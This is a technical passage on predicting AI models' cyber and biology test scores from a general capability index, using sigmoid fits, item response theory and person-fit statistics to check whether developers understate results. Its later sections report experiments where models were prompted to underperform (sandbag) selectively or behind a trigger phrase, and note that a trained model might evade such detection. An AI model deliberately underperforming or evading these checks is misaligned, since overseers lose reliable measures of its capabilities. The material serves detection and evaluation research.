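FrontierCyber is harder to explain this way. Its challenges require models to break into real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. On the challenges Irregular had labelled easy, the success rate rose from 14% to 63%, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. Chaining may still explain part of the rise, because finding and exploiting an unknown weakness takes many steps, but Irregular's scores don't show how far the failed attempts got.

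On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported an even sharper change. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. Twelve straight successes imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the range and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

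Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router made the attack easier by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

Zero Energy was therefore first too hard and then too easy to be useful for comparing these models, with no intermediate score for fitting a trend. Its realism contributes to this, because it has no planted route. The Last Ones has a planted route of 32 steps, so scorers can count how many a model completes. Without a set list of steps, partial progress is much harder to score.

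### What a jump does to the check

A jump can make a prediction wrong even when the expected score is far from the test's floor and ceiling. In the first section's numerical example, the cyber test had a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.10, and the model's general index was 162.5. The expected score was 56%, with a total error of about 11 points. Suppose the model's cyber ability is really 8 index points above its general ability, which is about as large as Mythos Preview's lead over the trend. Its true expected score is then 74%.

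Suppose a rule flags any score more than 18 points above or below the prediction. If the developer reports 74%, the residual is +18 points, right at the limit, and an honest developer could be suspected of exaggerating. If the developer reports 56%, the residual is zero. A report of 40% would also pass, at −16 points, although it is 34 points below what the model can do and hides more than a year's progress.

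A rule that flags only low scores would not flag a developer who honestly reports a jump, but it would still miss a jump that a developer suppressed. Refitting the curve after the first honest high score helps only if other developers' models make the same advance. For example, if an outsider had raised every prediction to match Mythos Preview's lead, they would have expected GPT-5.5 to score about 11 points more than it could on a test like this.

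Results from other cyber tests are more useful, provided someone other than the developer ran them. If those results imply a cyber ability of 170.5, the prediction rises to 74%, and a reported 40% is 34 points below it. The comparison would fail if the jump were limited to a skill the other tests didn't measure, or if the developer had supplied all the scores and lowered them together.

Independent testers also need the version of the model the developer will release. An honest report on the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have made the model look unremarkable next to GPT-5.5, even though the released version was about 7 months ahead of the trend.

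## Fitting and extrapolating a sigmoid

An outsider can get a prediction badly wrong even if every earlier score is honest and capability is growing at its usual pace. Several curves may fit the earlier scores about equally well but give different predictions for the next model. These predictions differ most when all the earlier scores are near the floor.

### Choosing a curve

The simplest choice is a straight line, which assumes that each index point adds the same number of percentage points to the score. That is nearly true in the middle of a test's range. On the imaginary 40-task test, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a line through the expected scores at 145 and 155 stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve between them. Outside that range, the error soon grows. At 160 the line predicts 96%, where the logistic curve predicts 88%, and at 135 it predicts −19%.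 Cutting the line off at 0% and 100% removes the impossible scores, but the predictions are still poor near the points where it reaches those limits.

A logistic curve with fixed ends has two parameters, like the line. It assumes that very weak models score 0%, that very strong ones score 100%, and that scores level off in the same way at both ends. When Ho and colleagues fitted both to the data behind the ECI, the cut-off line fitted slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.0095 against 0.0098 for the logistic curve. The scatter between models easily hides an 8-point difference between the two near the ceiling.

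The third option is to estimate the floor and the ceiling from the scores as well. This suits multiple-choice tests and tests with impossible tasks, but it needs scores near both ends, and a new test usually has them only at the bottom. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem when forecasting scores on three tests of AI agents by fixing the ceiling in advance. They set it at 100% for two tests and at 1.67 for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which a score of 1 matches human experts. They based the 1.67 on the test designers' estimates of how well anyone could do on each task.

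All of these curves are symmetrical, but scores on some tests don't rise symmetrically. The chance of completing the 32-step task from the previous section is 3% when each step is 90% reliable, 19% at 95% and 52% at 98%. A logistic curve through the first two scores predicts 73% for the third. An honest developer would therefore appear to fall 21 points short of the prediction, even though the test has no impossible tasks. The all-or-nothing rule makes the score rise quickly at first and then level off slowly, which no logistic curve can reproduce.

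### Why low scores cannot fix the curve

Take a logistic curve with a floor of zero and a ceiling $c$. For a model far below the test's difficulty, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve simplifies to

$$c\,\sigma(\alpha[C-D]) \approx c\,e^{\alpha(C-D)} = \left(c\,e^{-\alpha D}\right)e^{\alpha C}$$

The ceiling and the difficulty now appear only in the combination $c\,e^{-\alpha D}$. If we halve the ceiling and lower the difficulty by $\ln 2/\alpha$, the combination stays the same and so do the predicted scores. The logarithm of the score is a straight line in $C$, with slope $\alpha$ and intercept $\ln c - \alpha D$. We can therefore read $\alpha$ from the slope, but we can't recover both $c$ and $D$ from the intercept. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable.

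With a slope of 0.2, $\ln 2/\alpha$ is about 3.5 index points. A test with a ceiling of 100% and a difficulty of 150 should therefore look the same at the bottom as one with a ceiling of 50% and a difficulty of 146.5:

| Model's index value | Ceiling 100%, difficulty 150 | Ceiling 50%, difficulty 146.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 140 | 12% | 11% |
| 145 | 27% | 21% |
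| 150 | 50% | 33% |
| 160 | 88% | 47% |

Suppose the strongest model so far has an index value of 140. The two curves differ there by about 1.2 percentage points, while the standard error on 40 tasks is about 5 points. Separating the curves by two standard errors would take roughly 2,700 tasks, even if all models with the same index value performed equally well. The next model has an index value of 160, and its developer reports a score of 50%. That is 38 points below the first curve's prediction and slightly above the second's. The earlier scores give no reason to prefer either curve, so we can't tell from them whether 50% is unexpectedly low.

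The curves diverge only when a model reaches the steep part. At 150 they differ by 17 points, about twice the sampling noise on 40 tasks, but frontier models take almost nine months to go from 140 to 150.

People who fit S-curves to epidemics and technology sales have run into the same problem. The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows a rough S-shape, and early on it grows exponentially whether the epidemic will end up large or small. Using data from the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, Castro and colleagues showed in 2020 that you can't predict precisely when an epidemic will peak from its growth phase. The same was true of simulated data without errors, so better data wouldn't have solved the problem. Sales of a new technology also tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then level off as the market fills up. In 1994 Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to many simulated histories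 of this kind and found that the estimated ceiling becomes reasonably reliable once the data cover about half of the curve. On the 40-task test, that means waiting for a model at about 150.

Leaving out the lowest scores removes noise but adds no information about the ceiling. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts the average of ten tests and drops any model that scores less than 5 percentage points above guessing on one of them. This can also introduce a bias, since a weak model that got lucky stays in the data while an equally weak but less lucky one is removed.

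### Backtests

The usual way to test how well a method predicts is a backtest, which means fitting the curve without the later or stronger models and then comparing its predictions with those models' actual scores.

Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six question-and-answer tests from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted a logistic curve to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted the first two and tested on the third, and so on. One of their four predictors was the first principal component of the scores on the other tests, which is close to what a general capability index measures. Another was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They measured the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than a plain average does.

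| Predictor | Error on later models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other tests | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Computation used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

This is good evidence for using an index rather than the date. The setup is also close to the outsider's real task, because the component excluded the test being predicted. But the conditions made prediction fairly easy. Some test periods were as short as two months, and none of the six tests requires a model to carry out a long task.

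Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried the harder problem of predicting strong models' scores from those of weak models. They reduced the scores of 77 models on standard tests to three principal components. They then fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and predicted the scores of the other 30. Wei and colleagues had called several of the target tasks emergent. The predictions were accurate, even for some tasks on which the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, and much better than predictions from training computation. They were also accurate for 20 models released after Ruan and colleagues had published their curves.

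That seems to contradict the worked pair above, but Ruan and colleagues let the height of the curve vary only between 80% and 100% of the full scale, and the best fit was usually the full scale. In effect, they assumed that the ceiling was near 100%, which was right for simple tasks like unscrambling words. They also had dozens of models, while a new cyber test may have five. Their result shows that low scores can be enough when the ceiling is known. It wouldn't apply to a test like ExploitGym, where perhaps a third of the tasks are impossible.

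Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on two collections of agent tasks, where a model has to act over many rounds. They hid the best tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. Of their experiments, this is the most similar to a hacking test, but very few models were hidden. Kearns also objects that their principal components are fitted too closely to the tests used to calculate them, which would make predictions for a new kind of test less reliable.

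### The Cybench forecast

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast future scores, including on Cybench. They extrapolated the frontier's Chatbot Arena rating from release dates, then converted the rating into a score with a logistic curve. For January 2026, they predicted 55% with simple software and little elicitation effort, and 66% with the best published elicitation.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% in February 2026, far above that prediction, but it had 30 attempts at each puzzle. A model with a 15% chance of solving each puzzle on any one attempt would also score about 99% with 30 attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 would have done with one.

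Claude Mythos Preview gives a cleaner comparison, because its perfect score in April 2026 didn't depend on repeated attempts. The high-elicitation forecast rises from 66% in January to 90% in December, so it was roughly 75% for April. The actual score was about 25 points higher, though on a slightly smaller set of puzzles. Pimpale and colleagues also gave a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 for when the best score would reach 90%, and Mythos Preview reached that level at the very start of the interval.

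They had warned that their forecast might be too low because it didn't account for reasoning models and the extra computation those models use when answering. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend in general capability from September 2024, their forecast for the following year was also too low, but only slightly, probably because of reasoning models too.

The miss is weaker evidence against the outsider's check than against forecasts from dates. A forecast from dates can fail because the frontier advances faster than expected or because the curve from capability to score is wrong. Only the second would affect the check, since the new model's index value is already known. The Cybench result doesn't show which part failed, but it shows that an interval can be three years wide and still barely include what happened.

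Experts have done worse on virology. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and experienced forecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists on the VCT. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, around the time of the survey. Forecasting when models will pass a threshold is harder than predicting the score of a model whose general capability is known. Still, an outsider shouldn't lower a prediction just because experts find it implausibly high.

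AI models don't seem to be a good substitute. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to forecast how scores would develop in single runs. Across all the data sources, neither did better than repeating the last score. On flat stretches they predicted gains that never came, the opposite of the experts' mistake. A flat stretch at the bottom of a test gives a forecaster almost no information about later scores, and both people and models seem to rely on their general expectations about progress instead.

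### Predictions from training

Some research casts more doubt on whether test scores are predictable at all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that predicted scores from pre-training loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On others, the scores were very noisy, showed no trend, fell as the models improved, or rose and then fell.

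Lourie and colleagues counted 39% of tasks as predictable, meaning that their scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted a task that stays flat and then rises steeply in an S-shape as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although a logistic curve might describe it well in hindsight. Some of the other 28 tasks may therefore suit a sigmoid once there are scores on the steep part.

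They also compared two studies that had used some of the same tasks, and the results are more worrying for an outsider who collects scores from different testers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores in one study rose and fell as the models improved, while scores in the other followed a clean trend. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar, but the other study, which had a wider range of models, found one. An outsider whose earlier models are too similar could therefore mistake a problem with the choice of models for an unpredictable test.

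*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined which steps in scoring multiple-choice tests make the results less predictable. For each question, it calculated how closely the result followed the amount of training computation in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the available options, which brings in the wrong answers, cut that share to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

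A smoother score that gives credit for how confident the model is in the right answer was hardly more predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this research and likewise concludes that a careful choice of metric makes scores less irregular but doesn't make them all predictable.

These studies predict scores from the training process, mostly for small models. An outsider builds an index from other test scores, which already reflect many of a model's quirks. This makes prediction easier, so the failures in this research should apply only in part. But several of their causes still apply, including different answer formats and a narrow range of models, which are both common in the record of biology tests.

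### Where prediction works well

A fitted sigmoid is most reliable for models within the range of capability that earlier models have covered. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results from thousands of open-weight models on six tests. To predict the best score that developers can get from a given amount of pre-training computation, they fitted a curve with an estimated floor and ceiling that should have 98% of the models below it. They fitted it to the models from one period and checked it on those from the next, leaving out any new model whose computation was outside the range of the earlier ones.

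On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Few new models therefore scored above the curve on these tests, but a curve that was far too high would also be only 2 points off, because 100% of the models would fall below it. The sigmoid's average error on this measure was 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 when computation was ignored.

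The main exception was a test of hard mathematics problems, where new models kept scoring above the curve for the same amount of training computation. Developers had found better ways to train for mathematics. If the same happened in biology or cyber security, the predictions would be too low and an understated score could look normal. An index that includes mathematics and programming tests would reflect some of that improvement, unlike training computation.

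Using many tests together also helps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 tests, less than a quarter of the possible combinations, then hid some and predicted them from the rest. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points, close to the best result in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest. Two underlying factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the complete parts of the table. However, hiding single scores makes prediction easier than hiding all the later models, because the fit can still use other scores from the same model and probably from similar models.

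The *average* of several tests is easier to predict than any one of them. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which predicted overall scores on BIG-Bench from training computation but couldn't do so for individual tasks. An outsider could likewise predict a developer's average over ten cyber tests. If each prediction has an independent error of 10 points, the average has an error of only about 3. Should the developer have understated every score by 10 points, no single result would look strange, but the average would be more than three standard deviations too low. The opposite holds if the developer has understated one score by 30 points. That test would stand out by itself, but the average would move by only 3 points. It therefore makes sense to check both. (In practice the errors aren't fully independent, because a wrong index value shifts all ten predictions in the same direction.)

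### What an honest prediction interval has to include

A prediction interval is the range in which an honestly reported score should fall with a stated probability. It has to account for everything that could make the score differ from the prediction, including the possibility that the curve is wrong.

Suppose the new model scores 155 on the index and takes the 40-task test. The curve predicts a score of 73%. The table shows how much error each source adds, as a standard deviation. The index error is about the same as Epoch's for Claude Fable 5, and the errors for the curve and its ceiling are illustrative.

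| Source of error | Assumed size | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Luck on the 40 tasks | | 7 points |
| Differences between models with the same index value | 8 points in the middle of the range | 7 points |
| The model's index value | 2 index points | 8 points |
| The test's difficulty | 1.5 index points | 6 points |
| The test's slope | 0.03 | 3 points |
| The test's ceiling | 4 points | 3 points |

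If the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 15 points. A rule that flags the lowest 5% of honest reports would then set the threshold at 49%. With only the first two rows, the threshold would be 57%, and the outsider would flag about 13% of honest reports while believing the rate was 5%.

Many published intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. Pimpale and colleagues calculated theirs by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 random samples from their data and refitting the curves to each one. This captures how much the result depends on which models happen to be in the data. But every refit assumed a logistic curve with the same fixed ceiling and a steady trend over time, so the interval doesn't reflect uncertainty about those assumptions.

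A backtest gives a more realistic interval width because it includes whatever actually went wrong. The outsider can predict each earlier model's score from the models before it and see how often the score fell outside the interval. The outsider can also leave out one developer at a time, as *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does with 34 models from ten laboratories, to see how well the curve works for a developer whose models have different strengths from everyone else's.

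Forecasts from older data also need wider intervals. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used earlier evaluations to predict the next month's performance on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems. The error was more than twice as large with twelve-month-old evaluations as with one-month-old ones, and large errors were more common. Results from dangerous-capability tests may go out of date more slowly because the questions usually stay the same, but the software and token limits used in testing change just as quickly.

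Adding up separate errors no longer works when the earlier scores all come from the bottom of the test. The estimates of the ceiling and the difficulty then depend on each other, and the possible curves may predict very different scores with little in between. For a model at 160 in the worked pair, an outsider who gives the 100% ceiling a 90% chance and the 50% ceiling a 10% chance still has to allow for honest scores around 47%. Half of the scores on the lower curve would fall below 47%, and half of 10% is 5%, so a rule that flags the lowest 5% has its cutoff there. If the ceiling is in fact 100%, the developer could report 48% for a model that should score 88%, and the report would pass.

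Evidence about the ceiling would change this, but more scores from weak models wouldn't. An outsider might be able to learn from the test's designers how many tasks are possible, as Epoch did for ExploitGym. If nearly all 40 were possible, the 50% curve would be ruled out and the line would move up to about 74%.

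## Modelling the difficulty of single tasks

Two models can each solve 29 of 40 tasks even if one solves the 29 easiest and the other fails several easy tasks but solves some of the hardest. A check that predicts only the total can't distinguish between their reported results. An outsider who knows which tasks a model solved and how hard each one is can also check whether the pattern of successes fits the tasks' difficulty.

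The ECI's curve comes from item response theory (IRT), which gives each task its own difficulty. In educational testing, an "item" is a single question or task.

### From one parameter to three

The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, has an ability $\theta$ for each test-taker and a difficulty $b_j$ for each task $j$. The chance of success is

$$P_j = \sigma(\theta - b_j)$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% for a task one unit easier, and 95% for a task three units easier. The curve relating ability to the chance of success has the same shape for every task, but is shifted left or right depending on the task's difficulty. So if all models took the same tasks, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many it solved.

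The two-parameter model adds a slope $a_j$ for each task, usually called its discrimination, and the three-parameter model adds a guessing floor $g_j$:

$$P_j = \sigma(a_j[\theta - b_j]) \qquad\qquad P_j = g_j + (1-g_j)\,\sigma(a_j[\theta - b_j])$$

Success on a steep task now counts for more than success on a shallow one. The guessing parameter for a four-option question can be below 0.25 if a wrong option is tempting.

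A fourth parameter sets a ceiling on the probability of success at each task. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to find wrong answer keys. If stronger models are *less* likely to match the key, the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels from other language models.

Versions with more parameters need data from more test-takers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted all these versions to eight safety tests taken by up to 192 AI models. A statistical test rejected equal slopes on all eight, but the one-parameter version did better on seven under a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily. The slope estimates were also unstable. When they split the AI models into two halves and fitted each separately, the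 25 steepest items on one test kept only 28% of their slope in the second half. Adding mild assumptions about plausible slopes raised this to 68%.

A new hacking test may have results from ten models, with one attempt per model at each task. These results are most informative about a task's difficulty when every model has a 50% chance of solving it. Even then, the standard error of the difficulty is 0.63 units, or about 3 index points if the slope is 0.2 per index point. An outsider with so little data should probably stay with one parameter.

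### How task curves add up

The expected score on a test is the average of its tasks' curves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_j$$

In the imaginary 40-task test, every task had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. The table compares it with a second test whose tasks have the same slope but difficulties spread evenly from 130 to 170. The errors are standard errors of capability, in index points, and include only sampling noise.

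| Model's index value | Score, all tasks at 150 | Score, tasks from 130 to 170 | Error, all tasks at 150 | Error, tasks from 130 to 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 160 | 88% | 73% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 170 | 98% | 91% | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 180 | 99.8% | 98% | 16 | 6.5 |

Scores stay between 10% and 90% over 22 index points on the first test and 38 on the second, or 19 and 33 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. But the second test's curve is only half as steep in the middle. Someone who saw only the total scores would estimate a slope of about 0.1 for the second test and couldn't tell whether it consists of tasks with steep curves at many difficulty levels or tasks with shallow curves at one level.

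Knowing the difficulty of each task also makes scores on different parts of a test comparable. A model at 160 should solve 97% of the easier half of the second test and 50% of the harder half, so its score depends on which questions are counted. Developers create this problem when they report only the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test or leave out questions the model refused. An IRT estimate can adjust for the missing questions if the developer names the ones it counted and other models have answered them.

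### Difficulty from other models' results

The most direct way to estimate a question's difficulty is from how other models did on it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated difficulties and slopes from the results of 102 models on a public leaderboard. They then tested snapshots of six other models during training, choosing each question to be the most informative given the current estimate of the model's ability. On MMLU, a large exam in academic subjects, this method was less noisy than randomly sampling fifty times as many questions, and it better predicted results on a related test.

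The method also delayed saturation. With ten questions per test, measured ability had a rank correlation of 0.76 with training progress, compared with 0.48 for another way of choosing ten questions. But choosing questions well can't extend a test past its hardest question. The models were also mostly small and early in their development.

*CWE-bench* (2026) applied a one-parameter model to eleven recent agents (models with software that lets them use tools). Each agent tried 250 security tasks four times. The four strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, had overlapping ability intervals, so the test couldn't rank them reliably. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for these four, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the weakest group. Even the strongest agent had a predicted success rate below 50% on 66 tasks (interval 48 to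 78), about a quarter of the test, which leaves room to measure a stronger agent.

These difficulties are available only after models have taken the test. For a new test, an outsider needs to get them from a source that doesn't depend on model results.

### Difficulty from human time

Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In the original 2024 results, no model working without hints solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. First-solve time is objective, but it also depends on how many strong teams competed and which puzzle they opened first.

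METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, uses the time that a skilled person needs. Its time horizon $h$ works like AISI's, but for 50% success instead of 80%. If a task takes a person time $t$, the chance of success is

$$P = \sigma(\beta[\log_2 h - \log_2 t])$$

This is a one-parameter IRT model in which the logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to a model's ability, so exponential growth in horizons corresponds to linear growth on a scale like the ECI's.

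If $\beta$ is 0.6 and a model has a 50% horizon of three hours, it should solve 92% of 11-minute tasks and 14% of 25-hour tasks. An outsider could add up such probabilities to predict the total score on a test that no model has taken. The model's 80% horizon is only about a fifth as long, or 36 minutes, so comparing one tester's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would be a serious mistake.

A horizon has no upper limit, which makes a ceiling effect easy to overlook. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A model that solved all five in one attempt each could still have a true success rate as low as 55% on such tasks, at 95% confidence. Its results would not show whether its horizon was 30 hours or 300. A shortage of long tasks also limited AISI's estimates of cyber horizons.

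In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber tests, whose tasks took experts an estimated half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters acknowledged in a follow-up, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), that the models had only one attempt at each task.

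Lyptus Research also followed METR's method, working with ten professional security experts. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens. If Lyptus's trend continues, the horizon would be about ten hours by December 2026.

Going from 6 minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, or over two years at either study's estimated pace, but the models were only about eight months apart. Differences in tasks, human times and testing conditions therefore probably explain much of the gap, and an outsider shouldn't add one study's horizon to a curve fitted to another's.

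With the assumed $\beta$, a three-hour horizon fits Opus 4.6's near-perfect score on Cybench, because a 14% chance per attempt on the longest puzzle is enough when a model has 30 attempts. The comparison is rough because a winning team's time isn't the same as a typical expert's.

Human and model difficulty can also differ a lot. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and score near chance on GPQA's graduate science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Human time predicts model difficulty better within one kind of task. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found a linear relation between IRT difficulty and the logarithm of human time. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.42 between the two across a wider range of agent tasks.

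### Difficulty from experts and from the task itself

Experts can also sort tasks into tiers by difficulty. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero on the hard tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Tiers rank tasks but don't measure the gaps in difficulty between them, so nobody could have calculated this rise from earlier results on easier tiers. Each score also averages the strongest models at the time, with different software, so the scores don't follow a single model.

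Other researchers predict difficulty from the task's text. In 2025, Truong and colleagues did this for ordinary questions by applying a linear model to a numerical representation of the wording. ADeLe, a method from Zhou and colleagues, instead has a language model rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands.

Ge and colleagues extended Truong's approach to programming agents by adding the code the agent has to work on, the tests for its solution and a correct solution. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, their method reached 0.84, compared with 0.72 using only each agent's average success rate and 0.95 for an IRT model fitted to all the results. When they held out a whole test,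 SWE-bench Pro, their best AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.57 for a simple baseline and 0.91 for the IRT model fitted to all the results.

AUC can make such predictions look better than they are. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task in their data the same difficulty and still got an AUC of 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. They therefore compared predicted with actual difficulties for 5,230 tasks from 17 tests, including Cybench. The rank correlation was 0.40 on tests used in the fit and 0.23 on new ones. Given two tasks from a new test, their method picked the harder one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

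That is too weak for checking a report. Krsteski and Meyer also measured difficulty relative to the rest of each test, so their result doesn't show that text can predict a test's *overall* difficulty, which an outsider needs to predict a total score.

Language models may rate the same task's difficulty differently each time. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) avoids this by using only fixed properties of the prompt, the code and the correct solution, and finds that they predict agents' success. This approach requires access to the solutions, so the designer of a private hacking test could use it, but not an outsider who hasn't seen them.

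### Is the pattern of successes plausible?

Person-fit statistics measure how well a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers fits the IRT model. Suppose a model attempts five tasks, with success chances of 98%, 95%, 80%, 30% and 5%. Its expected total is 3.08, so a report of three successes looks perfectly normal. If the tasks are independent, the chances of solving only the first three and only the last three are

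$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 \times 0.95 \approx 0.495$$

$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.000012$$

The first pattern is about 41,000 times likelier than the second, although both totals are 3.

A common person-fit statistic, $\ell_z$, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability and compares it with what the IRT model expects. With $x_j = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure,

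$$\ell_0 = \sum_j \left[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right] \qquad \ell_z = \frac{\ell_0 - \text{E}(\ell_0)}{\text{SD}(\ell_0)}$$

The first pattern has a value of +0.7 and the second −7.7. Five tasks are too few for the normal distribution to apply, but we can add up the probabilities of all patterns at least as unlikely as the second. An honestly tested model would produce one of them about once in 45,000 tests.

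In practice, the ability estimate comes from the same answers as the statistic, which distorts the statistic's usual scale. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) re-examines a standard correction by Snijders. An outsider can avoid relying on that scale by setting the threshold from the statistic's values for models that nobody suspects.

Person-fit analysis works only if the tasks differ in difficulty. On the 40-task test where every task is equally hard, all patterns of right and wrong answers with the same total score are equally likely. Guessing also weakens the evidence. The chance of success on a four-option question never falls much below one in four, so a right answer to a hard question is not very surprising, though a wrong answer to a very easy one still is.

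### Tests on models that were told to fake

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried person-fit on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Their prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should behave as cautiously as possible. Some models were told to do this on every request, some only in their weakest category, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the person-fit threshold so that 10% of 171 ordinary models would fall below it.

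Person-fit detected 90% of the runs with faking in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with faking throughout. Each combination of prompt and type of faking had 10 or 11 runs, so even ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 74%. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high for this purpose. If 5 reports in 100 involved selective faking, the check would detect four or five of them and flag nine or ten honest ones.

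Underperformance on every item is hard to catch because it looks like a lower level of ability. A second check compared each model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model. It caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs for every type of faking. An outsider checking a new model has no earlier estimate, but can use the prediction from a general index in a similar way. Residuals from that prediction are better suited to detecting uniform underperformance, while person-fit is better suited to detecting selective underperformance.

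The experiment differs in two ways from the problem in biology and cyber security. The models in the experiment pretended to be safer and their scores went up, while a model that hides a capability would have to fail tasks it can solve. The models in the experiment were also following simple instructions, and a model trained to evade the check might be much harder to catch.

On multiple-choice questions, favouring certain answer positions may be another sign of deliberate underperformance. Clinical psychologists also treat scores below chance as a sign of faking, but *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform mostly favour certain positions rather than avoid the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffles the options to check whether a model is following the position or the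 content. It also warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both a normal score and a normal spread of answers.

### Finding leaked tasks

A leaked task is easier for models that saw it in training than it would otherwise be. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for this effect by comparing models' answers to original questions with their answers to paraphrases. They used results from models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked tests.

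The method caught five or six out of eight models that had seen the original questions, depending on how the models had been trained. (The paper's text gives rates of up to 86%, but the highest rate in its table is 75%.) It raised no false alarms on clean models, but only two were tested. It missed all eight models that had seen paraphrases instead, though comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions did reveal that leak.

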